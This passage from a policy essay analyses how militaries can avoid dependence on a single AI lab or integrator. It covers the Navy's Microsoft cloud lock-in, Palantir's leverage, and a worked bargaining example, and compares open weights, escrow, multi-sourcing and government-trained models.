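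Officials wrote this document to justify avoiding a competition, so they had a reason to emphasise the difficulties. Even if their estimate is double the real figure, the move would take a year and a half, more than twice as long as the Pentagon needed to move most of its classified work off Claude. The command now plans to use more portable containers, according to Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025).

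G2 Ops, a small company, previously managed this cloud service for the Navy using Microsoft's technology. The government could replace G2 Ops but not Microsoft. G2 Ops protested Microsoft's order, then worth $65 million, and lost in February 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2’s Protests*, 2026). Hosting an open model in the same way would free the Navy from an AI lab but leave it just as dependent on Microsoft.

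Palantir is often the scarce supplier in integration. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data. Each replacement leaves the Pentagon with one fewer system it could return to. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) describes a memo that orders agencies to find uses for Palantir's software but does not give the justification required for no-bid contracts.

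Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has an interest in saying so, because integrators like Palantir become more valuable when customers see models as interchangeable. Two weeks later, Toh and Mullins were less sure that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, though some of the press reports they relied on were from March.

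The worked example can show how an integrator might benefit from open weights. Suppose the ministry can't use any model without one integrator, and the two split equally what the ministry has left after paying the lab. With no fallback model, the ministry has 40 left and gives the integrator 20. With the open model as a fallback, it has 70 left and gives the integrator 35. The ministry pays the lab 30 less, but half of that saving goes to the integrator.

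Updating is the supplier's last source of leverage, because it requires strong open models and engineers who can adapt them, and few companies or people can provide either. Companies that publish strong open models can stop whenever they like, as Meta did for more than a year. The ministry also needs engineers to test each new model and adapt it to military data. If they work for a contractor, the ministry has to pay that contractor's price for every update. Employing some of them directly is probably the cheapest way for the ministry to regain some leverage, because they could also judge what the labs and integrators are selling.

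### Other ways to avoid depending on one lab

A military can reduce its dependence on a lab without using an open model. The alternatives differ mainly in what happens when a supplier refuses to renew the contract.

| Route | If a supplier refuses to renew | Supplier's limits on use | Newer versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights on government machines | The copy stays only if the contract allows it | Whatever the contract says | From the same lab |
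| Escrow | A third party releases the copy if the agreement covers refusal | Whatever the agreement says | Only those the lab has deposited |
| Contracts with several closed labs | The military moves to another lab | Those that all the labs share | From any lab still under contract |
| Government-trained model | No outside lab to refuse | None | The government must train them |
| Open weights, permissive licence | The copy stays | None | From any company that publishes them |

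Closed weights can run on government machines, as OpenAI's do at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported in January that OpenAI and Microsoft would install a reasoning model on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, and that researchers at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network that year, and by August the machine was running OpenAI's o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

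Having o3 on Venado gives the government much more physical control than OpenAI's later agreement with the Pentagon, under which the models run only in the cloud. The laboratory owns the computer and can keep secret questions on its own network. But this arrangement doesn't by itself give the laboratory a right to retrain o3 or to keep it when the agreement ends. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month the laboratory announced it was running o3, so the laboratory already needed OpenAI's cooperation to get the company's best model.

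In the worked example, a copy that the ministry must delete when the contract ends is worth nothing as a fallback, so the price stays at 60. If the ministry could keep the copy, and the ageing version was still worth 70, the price of next year's model would fall to 25. That would help the ministry more than the open model worth 60. A lab would expect this and charge heavily for permanent rights, but a ministry may find them worth buying for work that open models can't do.

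Escrow is a cheaper form of insurance. A lab would deposit its weights with a trusted third party, which would give them to the government under agreed conditions, such as the lab's bankruptcy. Software buyers have long made similar arrangements for source code, but no leading AI lab appears to have publicly agreed to one with a military. Bankruptcy is the easy condition to negotiate. A lab that refuses to support autonomous weapons is very unlikely to agree that its refusal should trigger the release of its weights. The government would also need to check that each deposited version worked and have enough chips ready to run it, or the weights would be useless in an emergency.

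The Pentagon has mostly chosen to contract with several suppliers. In November 2025, even before the dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth told defence contractors to maintain "at least two qualified sources for critical program content", as Bright and colleagues record. This is a good way to get low prices and recent models. But the second model isn't a ready fallback until the military has installed and tested it, and ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil more than six months after OpenAI agreed to supply it. American labs are also all subject to the US government, so an allied ministry that had contracts with four of them could lose all four through one export order.

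A government could also train its own model. Toh and Mullins want the US government to rebuild its ability to develop and oversee important parts of its AI, beginning with the data systems behind military models. They accept that this would be inefficient at first and don't propose that the government stop buying commercial technology. Their plan would avoid the expense of competing with the labs while giving the Pentagon more control over integration and data, where one company is now hard to replace.

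Training a whole model is much harder to justify as a bargaining tactic. In the example, a government-trained model worth 60 lowers the lab's price by the same amount as an open model worth 60, but the government has to pay to develop it and each new generation after it. Like the second F-35 engine, it would need very large savings to break even. A government might still want one for secret work in which it couldn't trust anyone else's training data, or because no country it trusts publishes a model good enough to start from.
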